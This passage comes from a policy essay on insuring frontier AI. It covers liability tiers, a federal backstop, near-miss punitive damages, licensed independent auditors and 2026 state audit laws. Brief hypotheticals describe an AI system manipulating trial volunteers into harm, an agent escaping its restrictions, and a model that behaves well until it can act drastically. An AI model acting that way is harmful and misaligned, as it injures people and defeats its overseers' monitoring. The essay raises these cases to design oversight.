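Weil also wants compulsory insurance, but for losses that private insurers can pay. The government would set a minimum amount of cover, and insurers would judge safety. They would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. A new frontier training run, or a decision to release a model's weights, would prompt a new assessment. Weil's version is easier to supply because it leaves out the largest disasters, but something else would have to deal with those.

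### Who would pay above the limit?

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025), a working paper, proposes three tiers of coverage. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the rarest and largest losses. Its precedents include nuclear power, terrorism, crops, floods and medical malpractice.

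These precedents show that public money can keep insurance available, but some are poor models for improving safety. For decades, federal flood insurance charged many owners less than their risk warranted, and in 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion of the programme's debt. Stetler's industry pool could repeat the mistake of the state funds for leaking fuel tanks unless it charges careless developers more.

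CSIS proposes a similar backstop but wants Congress to hold it in reserve until there is better data on AI losses. Its figures come from a July 2026 report whose 37 authors include staff of AIUC, large insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which could benefit from public support. Private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million, an industry-funded layer would add coverage in the low tens of billions, and the government would cover losses above that. The table assumes an industry layer of $20 billion.

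| Loss | Private layer | All developers together | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $4.5 billion | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $20 billion | $79.5 billion |

CSIS prefers this scheme to the American terrorism programme, which the July report criticises as a subsidy. Every company would contribute after a serious accident, as in the nuclear system the scheme copies. Five AI developers sharing $20 billion equally would owe $4 billion each, far more than an owner can owe for one reactor. They would therefore have a strong reason to watch one another.

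AI developers might also be unable to pay. Reactor owners can keep selling electricity after an accident elsewhere, but an AI disaster could cut every developer's revenue and share price just when they had to pay. Collecting part of the money in advance would reduce that danger.

CSIS also wants the law to define beforehand which failures qualify for the backstop, how large the losses must be and who decides. The long fight over Merck's NotPetya claim is a good argument for settling these terms early. CSIS is less convincing when it says an unused backstop would cost nothing, because a promise of public money can make developers and insurers less careful before anything goes wrong. The government could charge for the promise, but it would have no better idea than insurers of the right price.

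Congress also capped the nuclear industry's liability. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that a cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims, because a developer has no financial reason to prevent damage above the cap. He adds that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, so regulators can write rules that partly substitute for liability. Nobody can yet write such rules for frontier AI.

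### Charging developers for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for having risked the largest disasters. He would start with strict liability, because he thinks courts consider too little in negligence cases. In a negligence case against a driver, the court asks whether she was speeding, not whether she should have made the trip. Similarly, a court might ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but not whether the developer should have released the model at all.

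He would then add punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, whenever an AI system did limited harm in a way that could easily have led to an uninsurable disaster. In his example, a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. The court would make the company pay for their injuries and for the risk that the same kind of system might deceive people with far worse results.

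To make developers face the whole risk, the courts would need to set

extra damages per near miss = harm from the disaster ÷ near misses expected for each disaster

If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and 1,000 near misses happen for each disaster, the extra damages are $1 billion per near miss. If only ten near misses happen, the extra damages are $100 billion each, about three-quarters of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in September. Weil accepts that the method fails when near misses are rare. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he adds that it would not cover a disaster that came with no warning at all.

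Courts would also need to know the ratio of near misses to disasters, which insurers can't estimate either. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's damages would be lawful. It has, however, let courts consider harm that nearly happened. California doesn't allow insurers to pay punitive damages, so the threat of them there would put pressure on developers directly but give insurers no extra reason to inspect those developers.

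Huge damages for near misses would give AI developers a strong reason to hide them. Aviation took nearly the opposite approach by protecting pilots who report their mistakes. The two approaches could coexist if the law protected prompt reports of incidents that hurt nobody and kept the damages for cases with an injured victim. Companies would still hesitate, though, to report a pattern that might later help someone sue.

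### Private examiners with a public licence

Other writers want independent verification organisations, or IVOs, to check AI systems. The government would decide what results it wants and license private experts to test whether a system achieves them. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, developed an early version called regulatory markets, and the non-profit Fathom has promoted model laws for IVOs. Private experts can probably change their tests faster than a legislature can change its rules.

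Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own examiners. An examiner that wanted repeat business would have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS, whose report Fathom funded, replies that nobody supervised those agencies, whereas the state could withdraw an IVO's licence. This overstates the difference, because the Securities and Exchange Commission began supervising the agencies in 2007, though by then they had already given high ratings to many of the bad securities.

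CSIS also points out that an insurer relying on an IVO would still have its own money at stake. This is a good answer to the concern about lenient IVOs when there is an insurer. Without one, the government has to spot lenient IVOs itself, and Weil doubts that it could do so without the expertise it was relying on them to provide.

The state could instead choose the examiner. Between 2009 and 2011, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tried this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck their work. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully than those the factories hired, and the factories they audited polluted less.

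Several states passed laws on AI audits in 2026, but none of the laws in the table assigns auditors this way. The details for Connecticut and Illinois come from CSIS.

| State | Who may audit? | Must a frontier developer have an audit? | What is the audit worth in court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Registered auditors from 2029, some of them designated as IVOs | No | It is relevant but doesn't decide the case |
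| Connecticut (Public Act 26-100) | Up to five licensed IVOs, in a pilot from July 2027 | No | It has a defined weight as evidence |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Auditors the state doesn't license | Yes | Nothing |

Illinois also gives frontier developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set the criteria for IVOs by January 2028. The agency must consider whether an IVO is free of control by the company it audits. The company may pay the IVO market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. An IVO therefore can't earn a bonus for passing a company, but it could still hope that a passing grade will get it hired again.

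An earlier version would have granted immunity from civil lawsuits for harm caused by certified AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Weil argued that such immunity would encourage developers to do only what earned it. The law as passed grants no immunity. Under it, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, so an injured person can still argue that the examiner missed something. Fathom has an interest here too, since the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names it as the bill's source.

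AB 1405 covers anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors can't review their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. They also can't assign someone to an audit if that person was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the past year. On 18 September Newsom ordered the state to move some of the two laws' deadlines up by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of placing independent verification organizations (IVOs) inside frontier companies.

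OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected to California having a separate system, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI's support is unsurprising, since neither law requires it to hire an auditor. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require the largest developers to use licensed IVOs.

For now, insurers could make more use of the Californian system than the state does. An insurer could choose the IVO, pay it out of the premium and require the developer to cooperate with it. Like the first electrical testers, the IVO would then answer to a company that loses money when the IVO misses a fault.

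### Reports before liability

The record of cyber insurance supports Schwarcz and Wolff's proposal to put reporting ahead of liability. They argue that more liability would bring in more insurers, who may spend their effort on lawyers and symbolic precautions if they can't tell which safeguards work. Governments and insurers would at least learn what goes wrong from reports of incidents and safeguards.

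Nearly everyone else wants more reporting as well. Trout calls California's SB 53 a step in the right direction. CSIS wants a national database to which companies would report routine incidents voluntarily and anonymously, in return for some legal protection. They would have to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. CSIS argues that these reports would help attackers less than reports of software flaws do. That is true of a report that an AI invented a medical code, but a report on how an agent escaped its restrictions might be very useful to a criminal.

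Reporting alone does little to make a developer act. The highest penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter. Schwarcz and Wolff also concede that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers in deciding which safeguards to require.

### Do insurers do most or least about catastrophes?

Trout thinks insurers can do the most good on catastrophic risks. Developers have the weakest reasons to prevent disasters that would bankrupt them, and young companies tend to neglect dangers they have never experienced. An insurer with billions of dollars at stake has to study how a disaster might happen, watch its customers and demand safeguards, because it can't rely on pooling such risks or wait for claims to arrive. Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers can do the least about these risks, because there is no data to work from and nobody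 knows which safeguards would be enough.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to avoid large policies for AI catastrophes, and Trout agrees that they will unless the government intervenes. Their views conflict less than they seem to, because Trout is describing how much room there is for improvement and Schwarcz and Wolff are describing what insurers can do. They disagree mainly about whether an insurer legally required to carry the risk would discover precautions that developers had missed.

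Trout supports his case with research on pollution insurance. Insurance for frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have made companies more careless, while insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm. But one of his sources on tanks is the Michigan study, which had no uninsured owners for comparison. Leaks there were also common, and owners already knew that replacing old tanks would help. The study therefore shows that insurers can reduce expensive losses with known causes, but not that they can find the causes of a kind of disaster that hasn't happened before.

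A policy limit also weakens an insurer's incentive to prevent the largest losses. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. Removing that danger would be worth $100 million a year to the public, but only $2 million to an insurer with a $2 billion limit. For a 1% chance of a $2 billion loss, it would be worth $20 million a year to each. Weil likewise thinks that, for extreme risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. So the two main advocates of compulsory insurance disagree about what it can do about catastrophes.

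Trout answers that precautions probably don't change much once the possible damage is large enough, so the measures that stop a $2 billion disaster would also stop a $100 billion one. This is plausible for a stolen model or an agent that breaks out of a test, since better security helps regardless of how much damage would have followed. It is less plausible for a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do something drastic, because it might cause none of the smaller losses that would lead an insurer to act.

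Some of this could be tested before any catastrophe. An insurer could predict how often each developer's monitoring will miss staged attacks over the next six months, and outside evaluators could then run the attacks. If the insurer's predictions were no better than guesses based on company size, Schwarcz and Wolff would be right that it can't assess the risk. Developers could also apply an insurer's proposed safeguard to a random half of their internal agents, and testers who didn't know which agents had it could try to defeat it. That would show whether the safeguard works or would only help a developer look careful in court.

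Researchers would learn much less from comparing states with and without a mandate, as the Michigan study compared states with different tank insurance, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and they sell the same models everywhere. Even an insurer that passed both tests wouldn't know the yearly chance of a catastrophe, so it would have to rely more on its policy's conditions than on the price.
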